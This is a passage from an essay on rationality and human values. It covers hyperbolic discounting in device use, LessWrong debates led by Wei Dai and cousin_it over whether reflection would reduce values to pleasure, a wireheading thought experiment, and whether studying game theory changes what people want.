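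A small change to the example produces somebody more like her. Suppose the woman counts each year at 85 per cent of the one before, but also halves the value of everything after the present year. When she plans for next year, she halves the value of both options, so she still intends to abstain. When the year arrives, using the device scores 39.5 against 38.3 for abstaining, so she starts. She would have paid in advance for a lock on the device. Someone who saw only how much she used it couldn't tell her from Becker and Murphy's addict.

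The model takes people's preferences and discount rates as given. It shows that a person can consistently use a device heavily, but so can a person with a different discount rate consistently refuse to start.

### Whether reflection would simplify values

Reason may require more than consistency. If the woman thought long enough, she might decide that most of her apparent values were just habits and keep only a simple one, such as pleasure. Wei Dai raised this possibility in another LessWrong post. He was interested in the values people would endorse in reflective equilibrium, where their judgments and principles fit together and further thought changes neither.

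A user called cousin_it asked whether Wei Dai would really give up boredom or sympathy for other people. Wei Dai thought he might. He got bored, but saw no clear reason to turn this into a preference against repetition, and sometimes wished he got bored less easily. His dislike of a future in which people enjoyed the same thing over and over seemed to come mostly from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge.

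One reply was that very few possible sets of values are simple. Brains are full of accidental complications, so it would be surprising if everything in them came down to one rule. Wei Dai answered that some of the complications clearly don't matter, since nobody thinks, for example, that the random cursing of someone with Tourette's syndrome expresses that person's values. Both points are fair, but the first is weaker against pleasure than against a simple value picked at random, because pleasure already influences much of what people do.

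Pleasure may not be simple either. Another commenter listed questions that any pleasure maximiser has to answer, such as how to count duplicate minds and whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory could make a mind ten times as valuable. If we reflect and discard every value with arbitrary details, we may discard pleasure along with friendship. The same commenter thought that some complex values would survive because holding them makes people unwilling to give them up. Someone who loves her children, for instance, won't willingly reason her way out of loving them. But as somebody replied, holding a belief can also make people unwilling to give it up, and that is no reason to keep it.

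Cousin_it drew a different lesson, that the result of reflection depends heavily on where it starts. One person might begin by strengthening her defences against simpler values, and another by weakening them. In the thread about the scoring program, one user asked which of two buttons you would press if you were alone in the universe after completing a theory of everything. One button would repeat the 30 seconds of ecstasy at the discovery for five minutes, resetting your memory each time. The other would play mildly amusing cat videos. Two users had thought about their reasons at length but answered differently. The one who was drawn to wireheading chose the ecstasy without hesitation. The questioner would probably have chosen the cats, and would certainly have given up the ecstasy for a small new insight, such as another proof of Pythagoras's theorem.

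*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the further worry that learning to be rational may change what people want. The post criticises Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. It describes someone who tends to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. After studying game theory, he betrays his partner and gets a higher payoff. He may have done so either because he learned how to get what he already wanted or because he lost the wish to treat his partner well.

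Some commenters replied that knowledge changes only people's instrumental goals, the things they want as means to something else. If the player wanted only the payoff, he learned from game theory how to get more of it. If he also cared about his partner, betrayal was never his best move, and he misunderstood the theory if he thought it implied that he should betray. The commenters are right about what the theory implies, but the post is about how studying it affects people, and someone who misunderstands it may still end up with different values.

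Someone who studies the argument for cheap pleasure could learn that direct pleasure costs a hundredth as much as friendship, and this fact may properly change how she spends her money. If she also begins to think of her friends as sources of units of pleasure that a device could replace, she has changed her values, and neither the price nor the theory of rational choice requires that change. The theory does rule out circular preferences, but it doesn't determine which of them she should change.
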